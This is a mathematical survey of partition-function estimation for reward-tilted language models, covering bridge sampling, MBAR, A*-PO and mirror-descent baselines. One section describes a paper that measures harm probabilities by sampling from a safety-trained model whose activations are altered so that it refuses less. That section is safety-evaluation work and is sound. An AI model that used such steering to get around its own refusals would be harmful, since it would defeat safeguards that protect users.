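Bennett found the optimal bridge sampling estimator in 1976 for problems in physics, and Meng and Wong developed it for statistics in 1996. Its formula contains the unknown $Z$, so one starts with a guess for $Z$, computes an estimate, puts that estimate back into the formula, and repeats until it stops changing.

The solution has a simple interpretation. Mix up all $N = N_0 + N_1$ samples and forget where they came from. For a sample with reward $r_i$, the probability that it came from the target is

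$$s_i = \frac{N_1\,e^{\lambda r_i}/Z}{N_0 + N_1\,e^{\lambda r_i}/Z}.$$

If we substitute the best $\alpha$ into the formula for $Z$, replace expectations with sample averages, and simplify, we get $\sum_i s_i = N_1$. The estimate is the value of $Z$ at which the probabilities $s_i$ add up to $N_1$, the number of target samples.

On the hard problem, eight base-model samples will usually all be wrong, which gives an estimate of 0 for $\log Z$. If we add eight exact target samples, about five will be correct, and with five the equation gives $Z \approx 2.57$ and $\log Z \approx 0.94$, close to the true 0.906. With four correct target samples the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0.67, and with six it is 1.30. Most of the information comes from the wrong answers, whose share of the target is $(1-p)/Z$. The drawback is that rejection sampling takes about 60 attempts to produce each target sample.

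### Combining many tilts

Bridge sampling also fails if the two distributions hardly overlap, and a ladder solves this problem too. Draw $N_k$ samples at each tilt $\lambda_k$, with $N$ samples in all. Together they resemble draws from the mixture

$$q_{\mathrm{mix}}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}\,\frac{e^{\lambda_k r(x,y)}}{Z_k}.$$

Importance sampling from a mixture of this kind is known as umbrella sampling. The base model's probability cancels in the weights, and the estimate of each partition function is

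$$\hat Z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\lambda_j r_i}}{\sum_k N_k\,e^{\lambda_k r_i}/\hat Z_k}.$$

Each tilt has one such equation, and every equation contains all the partition functions, so the equations have to be solved together. They determine only ratios, because multiplying every $\hat Z_k$ by the same constant leaves them true. Including the base model with $\hat Z_0 = 1$ fixes the scale. This method is called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), and it reduces to Bennett's method when there are two distributions.

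The same weights give the probability of any set $A$ of responses under the base model, even if the base model itself almost never produces one:

$$\Pr(A) \approx \sum_{i:\,y_i\in A}\frac{1}{\sum_k N_k\,e^{\lambda_k r_i}/\hat Z_k}.$$

Dorman and colleagues check that neighbouring distributions overlap enough. They measure overlap as the average probability of attributing a sample from one distribution to the other, and require at least 0.03. In the Gaussian example with equal sample sizes, the overlap between the base model and the target without intermediate distributions would be about 0.01, which is too low.

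Unlike annealed importance sampling, MBAR requires the samples at each tilt to follow that tilt's distribution. If a chain has not equilibrated, the estimate can be too high or too low, and this error disappears only as the chains get longer.

### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested this approach on TinyStories-8M, a language model with 8 million parameters. They asked how often it produces very hard-to-read text, and how often it produces text with an extremely high or low probability. They measured reading difficulty with the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires from the average lengths of its words and sentences. They capped the index at 15, slightly above the level for a university student.

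All the main results are for completions of one 16-token prompt about a rhinoceros. For each of the two measures, the chains moved through ten increasingly strong tilts towards high values and ten towards low values, with 40,000 suffix moves at each tilt and 400,000 samples per tilt in total. The analysis discarded the first 10% of each run and every tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much, then combined the remaining samples with 200,000 ordinary ones. The comparison method used 4.2 million ordinary completions. A suffix move generates only 50 tokens on average, so the two methods each generated roughly 400 million tokens.

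The combined estimate reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those that ordinary sampling could detect, and its confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. The accuracy of the tail estimates is less clear, because there is nothing independent to compare them with. Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with the first half of each run. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The largest changes were about as large as the confidence intervals' half-widths, so unfinished mixing contributed about as much to the error as random variation.

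They also saw how mixing failed. Chains with a strong tilt towards unreadable text often got stuck in repetition, such as a character's name that went on as "rururu" for dozens of syllables. The model gives such text a high probability once it has started, and the chain rejects new endings because they are nearly always more readable. As one remedy, they propose parallel tempering, which runs chains at all tilts at once and sometimes swaps their responses. On four other prompts, with half as many moves per tilt, the method reached further into the tails than ordinary sampling in all but one case.

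### No published run on a tilted language model

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published run of annealed importance sampling on a reward-tilted language model, although several works use related methods:

- He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, cover tilted models, but their intermediate distributions are over shorter texts, as in the sequential Monte Carlo of Zhao and colleagues, and not over weaker tilts.
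- *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) anneals whole responses, but to find good answers and not to estimate $Z$.
- *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses parallel tempering, also for sampling.

The chains of Dorman and colleagues come closest to annealed importance sampling. Each chain starts from an ordinary completion and moves through ten increasing tilts, which is all the method requires. Computing a weight from the reward at each change of tilt and multiplying these weights together would give an estimate of $Z$ without extra sampling. With about ten chains in each direction, the estimate would be noisy, but it would be unbiased even if the chains had not equilibrated at each tilt, so a large disagreement with MBAR could reveal poor mixing.

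### Harm probabilities from a steered model

A better proposal can help with a pass/fail measure, where gradual tilting can't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) estimates the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful response to a given request. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if an automated judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the safety-trained model is the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, this probability is the partition function of the base model restricted to harmful responses, and the importance weight is $h\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q$. The proposal $q$ is the same model with its internal activations altered so that it refuses less often.

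A strongly altered model produces more harmful responses, but they are less like those of the original, and the ratios vary more. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues mix the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and they can switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Token ratios after the switch are exactly 1, so those tokens add no noise to the weight. The authors choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point by minimizing an importance sampling estimate of the forward KL divergence from the restricted distribution to the proposal. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for all requests.

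The main test compared 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 plain ones on 313 harmful requests for each of five open-weight models. The two estimates agreed well for most requests. As the number of samples grew, the weighted estimates approached the 10,000-sample values much faster than the plain ones did. The paper reports a 10- to 20-fold saving.

A proposal does not have to be especially good to produce this kind of agreement. At a harm probability of 0.001, an estimate from 10,000 plain samples has a typical relative error of 32%. A thousand weighted samples match that if their weights have a $\mathrm{CV}^2$ of about 100, compared with 999 when the original model is its own proposal. The reference values are also imprecise, since an observed rate of 0.001 in 10,000 plain samples has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

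The comparison leaves out every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, so it can't check the smallest estimates, one of which is $5\times10^{-12}$. The exclusion also distorts the comparison near the smallest probabilities that 10,000 samples can detect. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, the plain samples contain no harmful response about 90% of the time, and the request is excluded. Otherwise, the plain estimate is at least $10^{-4}$, ten times too high, and an accurate weighted estimate looks too low. A weighted estimate can also be too low because the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful response that the original produces. Plain samples could reveal that error only where harmful responses are common enough to count.

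## A*-PO: optimal values from eight base-model samples

Annealing, bridge sampling and sequential Monte Carlo can use thousands of samples on a single prompt. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems involves thousands of prompts, so only a few samples per prompt are practical. A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, uses eight base-model samples to estimate each training prompt's soft optimal value, $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$. It computes these estimates before training starts and keeps them fixed throughout.

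### The two stages

Stage one draws $N$ responses to each prompt from the base model, scores them 0 or 1 with a checker, and computes

$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right).$$

This is $\beta$ times the log-mean-exp estimate, so it is too low on average. The stage needs no gradients, and many machines can generate the responses in parallel.

Stage two trains the policy. Each step draws one response per prompt from the current policy and reduces the squared error

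$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

The difference $r - V^*$ is known as the optimal advantage, written $A^*$, which gives the method its name. The definition of the target implies that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

The target therefore has zero loss when $V^*$ is exact. Conversely, any policy with zero error on every response equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-V^*)/\beta}$, which is the target.

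Standard methods compare each reward with an estimate of the current policy's average reward, which changes during training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict this average, and GRPO estimates it by sampling several responses to each prompt at every step. A*-PO uses the precomputed $\hat V$ instead, so it doesn't need a critic or several responses per prompt at each step.

### Two KL coefficients

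The algorithm as stated has one $\beta$, but the experiments use $\beta_1 = 1/2$ to estimate $V^*$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$ to train the policy. Brantley and colleagues explain that the larger value gives a smoother estimate and the smaller one constrains reward maximization less.

The two coefficients define very different values. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, the exact $V^*$ is about 0.03 at $\beta = 1/2$ and about 0.995 at $\beta = 0.001$. The estimate also has simple limits at both extremes. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and $\hat V$ tends to the mean reward of the $N$ samples. When $\beta$ is small, the highest reward in the sample, $M$, dominates. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between $e^{M/\beta}/N$ and $e^{M/\beta}$, so

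$$M - \beta\log N \;\le\; \hat V \;\le\; M.$$

With rewards of 0 or 1, $\hat V$ therefore tends to 1 if any of the $N$ samples succeeded and to 0 otherwise. For eight samples:

| Correct responses out of 8 | $\beta\to\infty$ | $\beta = 1/2$ | $\beta = 1/8$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
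| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\beta = 0.001$, a single lucky response moves the estimate from 0 to 0.998. The estimate is more stable at $\beta = 1/2$, where the same response moves it by only 0.29 and further successes still make a difference.

In return, A*-PO gives up the zero-loss property. With $\hat V = 0.03$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$, zero loss would require the policy to make correct responses about $e^{969}$ times as likely as under the base model. If the base model gives them a total probability of 0.01, no policy can reach zero loss, because it can make them at most 100 times as likely.

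This matters less than it seems, because stage two trains on the policy's own responses. The gradient of the loss is

$$2\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - r(x,y) + \hat V(x)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Since $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, the term with $\hat V$ vanishes, leaving $-2\beta_2$ times the gradient of the KL-penalized objective $J$ with coefficient $\beta_2$. The average update therefore points towards the target at $\beta_2$, whatever the value of $\hat V$. In reinforcement learning terms, $\hat V$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. A lemma by Brantley and colleagues contains the same cancellation for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features apart from normalization.

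The cancellation is nearly exact in their experiments, where each batch is used for two updates and its responses are at most one update old. *PVPO* (2025) uses the large-$\beta_1$ limit as its baseline, which is the average reward of responses sampled in advance from a reference policy.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) criticizes A*-PO for restricting how far the policy can move from the base model. At $\beta_2 = 0.001$ the restriction is weak, because making a response $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely incurs a penalty of only 0.01 in reward.

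### When the responses are old

If an older policy wrote the responses, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ no longer averages to zero, and errors in $\hat V$ change what the policy learns. This happens in OAPL, a successor to A*-PO that Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. OAPL uses the policy that generates the responses as its base model, replaces it only every 50 to 400 or so updates, and estimates $V^*$ from eight of its responses. Ritter and colleagues also use two coefficients, 1 and 0.001, and justify this only as extra freedom in tuning.

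Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*. They show that with a single coefficient and a small group of samples, the probabilities implied by the average advantages add up to less than 1. The fitted policy has to add the missing probability, and it adds most of it to the responses with the highest rewards, which makes it more aggressive than the intended target. A larger $\beta_1$ lowers $\hat V$ and pushes the implied total above 1, so the fit has to hold the highest probabilities down.

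In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and responses 32 updates old, OAPL with a single small coefficient collapsed. Its responses lost diversity and its accuracy fell. These results support avoiding a single small coefficient, but they don't show how much a second coefficient helps, because the experiments did not include the two-coefficient version that Ritter and colleagues use.

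### What the theorem guarantees

Brantley and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average reward during training falls short of the target's. They assume one coefficient $\beta$ throughout, a set of policies that contains the target, and a limit $C$ on the size of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They also assume that the base model's pass rate on every prompt is at least some floor $v > 0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

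$$\left(\frac{D\,R_T}{T\beta^2}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{D\,C^2\log(1/\delta)}{T\beta^2}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{m^2 D\log(|\mathcal X|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad m = \min\left(e^{1/\beta}-1,\;\frac1v\right).$$

Here $D$ measures the complexity of the set of policies, and $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts. The regret $R_T$ is the total regression loss during training minus that of the best fixed policy. Longer training shrinks the first two terms if the regret grows more slowly than $T$. The last term comes from the error in $\hat V$, and only more base-model samples reduce it. Since it falls as $N^{-1/4}$, halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

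The factor $m$ describes how sensitive $V^*$ is to the pass rate. Differentiating $V^* = \beta\log\big(1 + p(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)$ gives

$$\frac{dV^*}{dp} = \frac{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}{1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

which is at most $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ and also at most $\beta/p$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the first limit is astronomically large, and only the floor on the pass rate keeps $m$ under control.

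These results give no useful guarantee at $N = 8$. With $\beta = 1/2$, a floor of 0.05, and both $D$ and the logarithm set to 1, the last term is 1.5, whereas the shortfall can't exceed 1 when rewards are 0 or 1. At $\beta = 0.001$, the last term is 2.7, and the first two include a factor of about 32 from $\beta$ alone.

The proof also has a gap when none of a prompt's samples succeed. It limits the slope to $\beta/v$ between the true pass rate and the observed one, but the observed rate can be 0, where the slope is far steeper. For a pass rate of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.001$, eight failures give $\hat V = 0$ when the exact value is 0.997, whereas the proof's argument would put the error at 0.001. All eight samples fail for 66% of such prompts. The theorem still holds, up to constants, because its last term is too large for the bound to be informative whenever such misses are likely. If all 7,500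 prompts in a training set had a pass rate of 0.05, each would need more than 230 samples to give a 95% chance of at least one success on every prompt.

The assumption does not hold for a prompt that the base model can never solve. The estimate is still exact, because $\hat V$ and $V^*$ are both 0, but there is nothing to learn.

A second theorem covers a setting closer to the actual algorithm, where log-linear policies are trained by gradient descent on fresh responses. Its bound contains neither $N$ nor the floor on the pass rate, as we would expect if $\hat V$ is only a baseline.

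Brantley and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that training needs no special exploration as long as the base model sometimes succeeds. But in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where gradient ascent on $J$ can take exponentially many steps to reach near-optimal reward, even though the base model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. Reward rises early in training while the best response becomes extremely unlikely, and the gradient then almost vanishes. This happens even with exact gradients, for any KL coefficient.

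The results are compatible because Brantley and colleagues assume either low regret or a condition that keeps the gradient informative, and the collapse violates that condition. The collapse can't happen in this form on a single prompt with rewards of 0 or 1, where the probability of a best response equals the expected reward. When many prompts share one network, progress on some could still make success on others rarer.

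### Speed, memory and accuracy

The main comparison trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Besides PPO and GRPO it included REBEL, an earlier regression method that learns from pairs of responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak GPU memory | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 62.8% | 39.6% |
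| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6% | 56.9% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

The time for A*-PO includes stage one. MATH500 has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the four methods are hard to tell apart on accuracy. The results for the smaller models are similar. A*-PO is clearly faster, but its memory use is much lower only when compared with PPO and REBEL.

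Reward rose at a similar rate per training step for all four methods, so A*-PO is faster because each step takes less computation. Over 25 passes through the data, it generated 33 responses per prompt, including the eight from stage one, while GRPO generated 50. GRPO had only two responses per prompt at each step, and it learns nothing from a pair that are both right or both wrong. Ritter and colleagues used eight with GRPO. The experiment doesn't show how A*-PO compares with GRPO at larger group sizes.

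With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A*-PO training took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 15.2% for the base model to 21.6% with A*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO.

### What the plateau at eight samples means

Brantley and colleagues varied $N$ from 1 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The regression loss fell steadily as $N$ grew, which they took as a sign that the estimate of $V^*$ was becoming more accurate. The training reward rose almost steadily, while accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about $N = 8$.

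There is another explanation. Because $\beta_2$ is so small, the log-ratio term contributes little at first, and the loss is roughly $(r-\hat V)^2$. If the current policy solves a problem with probability $s$, this averages

$$s(1-s) + (s-\hat V)^2,$$

which is smallest when $\hat V = s$. The loss therefore measures how well $\hat V$ predicts the policy's own pass rate.

Suppose the base model solves a problem half the time and training has raised that to 70%. At $\beta_1 = 1/2$ the exact $V^*$ is 0.72, close to the new pass rate, and direct calculation gives:

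| Base-model samples $N$ | Typical error of $\hat V$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Eight samples achieve most of the possible reduction in loss, although $\hat V$ is still typically off by 0.15 and 32 samples would halve that error. One would expect accuracy to plateau once the baseline is good enough, so the plateau is not evidence that $V^*$ is well estimated, especially at the coefficient used for training.

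The sweep of $\beta_1$ supports the same conclusion. As $\beta_1$ fell from infinity towards 1/8, the loss at the start of training rose, but the final loss, the training reward and the accuracy on MATH500 improved. At the start, the policy is the base model, so the base model's mean reward is the best prediction. Later the policy succeeds more often, so a higher value predicts better. Brantley and colleagues warn that with $\beta_1$ below 1/8, the estimate may be higher than the model can achieve. But the exact $V^*$ at $\beta_2 = 0.001$ would be even higher, because it is close to 1 for almost every problem the base model can solve.

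The A*-PO paper's explanation for the plateau is that the trained models' accuracy falls between the base model's chances of solving a problem in four and in eight attempts, so $V^*$ should be at least the four-attempt chance. This explanation fits a very small $\beta_1$ better than the value used in the paper. For a pass rate of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 99.6%, while $\hat V$ at $\beta_1 = 1/2$ averages 0.70.

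A direct test would compare the eight-sample estimates with values from hundreds or thousands of base-model responses to the same prompts.

### Dropping prompts with no successes

Stage one also identifies problems on which all $N$ base-model responses fail. The main experiments kept these problems, but a separate test removed them. At $N = 8$, removing them cut training time by 28% and produced the model with the highest MATH500 accuracy in the test. Filtered and unfiltered runs scored similarly overall, so the evidence for the time saving is stronger than the evidence for an accuracy gain. Hugging Face's *A2PO*, an implementation of A*-PO in the TRL training library, removes such problems by default.

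A problem that the base model fails eight times may still be solvable. The filter removes a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 in 43% of cases, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 in 66%. Over 25 passes with one response each, a policy no better than the base model would still have a 72% chance of solving the problem with the 0.05 pass rate at least once. Filtering should therefore do more harm on a training set with many hard but solvable problems.

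A low estimate of $V^*$ does not stop the policy from learning a correct response, because even when $\hat V$ is 0, that response has an advantage of 1, the largest possible. Hugging Face also warns that A*-PO cannot exceed the base model's success rate over $K$ attempts because the estimates come entirely from base-model samples, but that doesn't follow. In the long-response experiment, A*-PO raised the share of test problems solved within 32 attempts from 42.5% to 50.8%. Ritter and colleagues likewise found that OAPL improved success rates on mathematics problems for every number of attempts they tested, up to 256.

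## Kimi-style mirror descent: the mean reward in place of log Z

A*-PO tilts the same base model throughout training, so each prompt has one partition function and one batch of samples can estimate it. Policy mirror descent works in rounds, and each round tilts the policy that the previous round produced. Each prompt therefore has a new $Z$ in every round, and only a handful of fresh responses are available to estimate it. Moonshot AI trained its 2025 models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 with a version of this method that uses the average reward in place of $\log Z$.

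### A new Z in every round

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$. The round's objective is expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, and the best policy is the tilted distribution with $\pi_t$ as the base model:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{t\,r/\beta}$, and the product of the rounds' partition functions would be the original model's partition function at tilt strength $t/\beta$. The rounds would then be like the rungs of an annealing ladder. With rewards of 0 or 1, each round would multiply the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, so at $\beta = 1$ a pass rate of 0.01 would rise above one half in the fifth round.

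Huang and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, several mirror descent methods that move the base model, including Kimi's, avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can suffer when the base model is fixed. A strong KL penalty keeps each round easy, and the policy still reaches a high reward over many small rounds.

### Two regressions

Taking logarithms of the update shows that the log ratio of the round's final policy to $\pi_t$ should equal $r/\beta - \log Z_t$ for every response.

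Xu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a policy to this by least squares, using responses from $\pi_t$. One subtracts a log-mean-exp estimate of $\log Z_t$. The other, Kimi's, subtracts the mean reward divided by $\beta$, so the regression target becomes $(r-\bar r)/\beta$.

The substitute $\bar r/\beta$ is the mean-log estimate of $\log Z_t$ with $\pi_t$ as both the base model and the proposal. On average it is therefore a lower bound that more samples do not tighten. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the size of the gap as a KL divergence:

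$$\beta\log Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}).$$

For a pass rate of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.05$, the left-hand side is 0.77 and the mean reward is 0.01.

In A*-PO an error of this size would do little harm, because the training responses come from the current policy and the baseline averages out. In mirror descent that is true only of the first update in a round. After that the policy has moved, the responses are old, and the baseline affects what the policy learns. To see how, let $b$ be the number subtracted from the reward. The residual $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t) - r + b$ has an average under $\pi_t$ of $b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)$. Its mean square is its variance plus the square of that average, so the loss is

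$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t} - r\right] + \beta^2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi) - d\big)^2, \qquad d = \frac{b-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]}{\beta}.$$

The variance does not depend on $b$ and is zero only at the tilted target. The second term is smallest when the policy is at a distance $d$ from its starting point, $\pi_t$. When $b = \beta\log Z_t$, $d$ is the tilted target's distance from $\pi_t$, by Zhang's identity, so the target minimizes both terms. When $b$ is the mean reward, $d$ is zero, and the second term pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$.

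Huang and colleagues derive the mean-reward case of this formula. They also show that for log-linear policies the mean-reward loss is convex everywhere, while the loss with the exact $\log Z_t$ is convex only locally. Judging from the formula, this is because the square of a convex distance is convex, but the squared difference between that distance and a fixed positive value rises again once the policy is closer to $\pi_t$ than that value.

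### The hidden penalty

Xu and colleagues worked out where the mean-reward regression ends up with unlimited samples and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ be the factor by which a response's probability changes, and let $\Delta(y)$ be its reward minus the mean. Minimizing the squared error, subject to the new probabilities adding up to 1, gives

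$$\log\rho(y) + \kappa\,\rho(y) = \frac{\Delta(y)}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho(y) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,W\!\left(\kappa\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\right),$$

where the Lambert function $W$ is the inverse of $w \mapsto w e^w$, and $\kappa \ge 0$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Averaging the first equation over $\pi_t$ shows that $\kappa = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$.) An exact tilt subtracts the same number, $\log Z_t$, from every response's log ratio. The mean-reward version subtracts $\kappa\rho(y)$, which is largest for the responses that grow most.

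The same policy is the exact solution of a different problem. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) - \frac{\kappa\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Replacing $\log Z_t$ with the mean reward is therefore equivalent to adding a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. With rewards of 0 or 1, the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty tends to $p(1-p)/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero, where $p$ is the pass rate of $\pi_t$, so this penalty remains even when the KL penalty is close to zero.

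In that limit, the penalty for raising the pass rate from $p$ to $s$ is $(s-p)^2/2$. Near $s = 1$, the penalty cancels a fraction $1-p$ of each further gain in pass rate, so the incentive to remove the last wrong answers is $p$ instead of 1. This fits what Xu and colleagues find for small $\beta$: one round multiplies the probability of a wrong response by about $e^{-p/\beta}$, compared with $e^{-1/\beta}/p$ for the exact tilt.

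Solving the equations numerically gives the pass rate after one ideal round:

| Pass rate before | Exact tilt, $\beta=0.2$ | Mean reward, $\beta=0.2$ | Exact tilt, $\beta=0.05$ | Mean reward, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.16 | above 0.999 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The mean-reward version is much more cautious on hard problems and hardly differs on easy ones.

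### The 1/p threshold

With unlimited samples, then, estimating $\log Z_t$ gives faster progress than using the mean reward. Xu and colleagues argue that the mean reward can do better with few samples. In their analysis, each response's target uses an estimate from the other $n-1$ responses in its group, and they compare each version with the policy it would reach with unlimited samples.

They find that the $\log Z$ version changes behaviour at about $n = 1/p$, the group size at which successes start to appear. The squared error of the targets can be as large as $1/\beta^2$ below this threshold and falls as $(1-p)/(pn)$ above it. The mean-reward version has no such threshold, because one success among $n$ responses moves the mean reward by only $1/n$.

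Direct calculation at $\beta = 0.05$ shows how different the two are with 16 responses per group, so that each estimate uses 15. The entries are averages, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Pass rate | Exact $\log Z_t$ | Log-mean-exp estimate | Mean reward divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 2.4 ± 6.0 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 17.7 | 14.1 ± 7.2 | 2.0 ± 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 19.3 ± 0.3 | 10.0 ± 2.6 |

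At a pass rate of 0.01, neither column is close to $\log Z_t$. The log-mean-exp estimate is 0 in 86% of cases and at least 17 in the rest, while the mean reward is wrong by about the same amount every time. With 1,000 responses, the log-mean-exp estimate would be 15.3 ± 0.4. At a pass rate of 0.1, the group is larger than $1/p$, but a fifth of the estimates still come from 15 failures, so $1/p$ responses is a minimum and a reliable estimate needs more. At a pass rate of 0.5, the log-mean-exp estimate is accurate and less noisy than the mean reward. The case for the mean reward therefore depends on hard problems. Xu and colleagues suggest varying $\beta$ with a prompt's pass rate but did not test this.

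Huang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their convergence guarantees. To bring the reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the mean-reward version needs a KL coefficient that grows roughly as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The $\log Z$ version can keep its coefficient fixed but needs about $1/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt. Compared with the mean-reward version, it needs fewer gradient steps by a factor of about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ but more samples by the same factor.

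### Competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Each round drew 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and then made 16 updates before sampling again. Rewards were +1 and −1. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 attempts at each problem:

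| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| | Policy gradient with fresh samples | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| | Mean reward, $\beta=0.005$ | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| | Mean reward, $\beta=0.01$ | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| | Mean reward, $\beta=0.02$ | 22.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.6% | 27.9% |
| | Mean reward, $\beta=0.01$ | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| | Mean reward, $\beta=0.1$ | 50.8% | 37.2% |

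The gains over GRPO on the larger model are big, but GRPO is known to be unstable on mixture-of-experts models. GSPO, a GRPO variant designed to fix that, averaged 44.0% over the two exams, the same as the better mean-reward run. On the smaller model, GSPO did no better than GRPO, and the mean-reward runs were roughly level with the policy gradient that drew new samples for every update. Each exam has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. Mirror descent clearly saved time, because sampling in large batches cut the time per token by a factor of about 4.5, but this saving is unrelated to the choice of baseline.

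The $\log Z$ version was highly unstable on the 7-billion-parameter model and could collapse even with a much larger $\beta$. Xu and colleagues recorded the sharpest drop in any response's probability during each round. These drops were smaller in the mean-reward version and grew as accuracy improved, as expected from the factor $e^{-p/\beta}$.

### OAPL and the cap of log G

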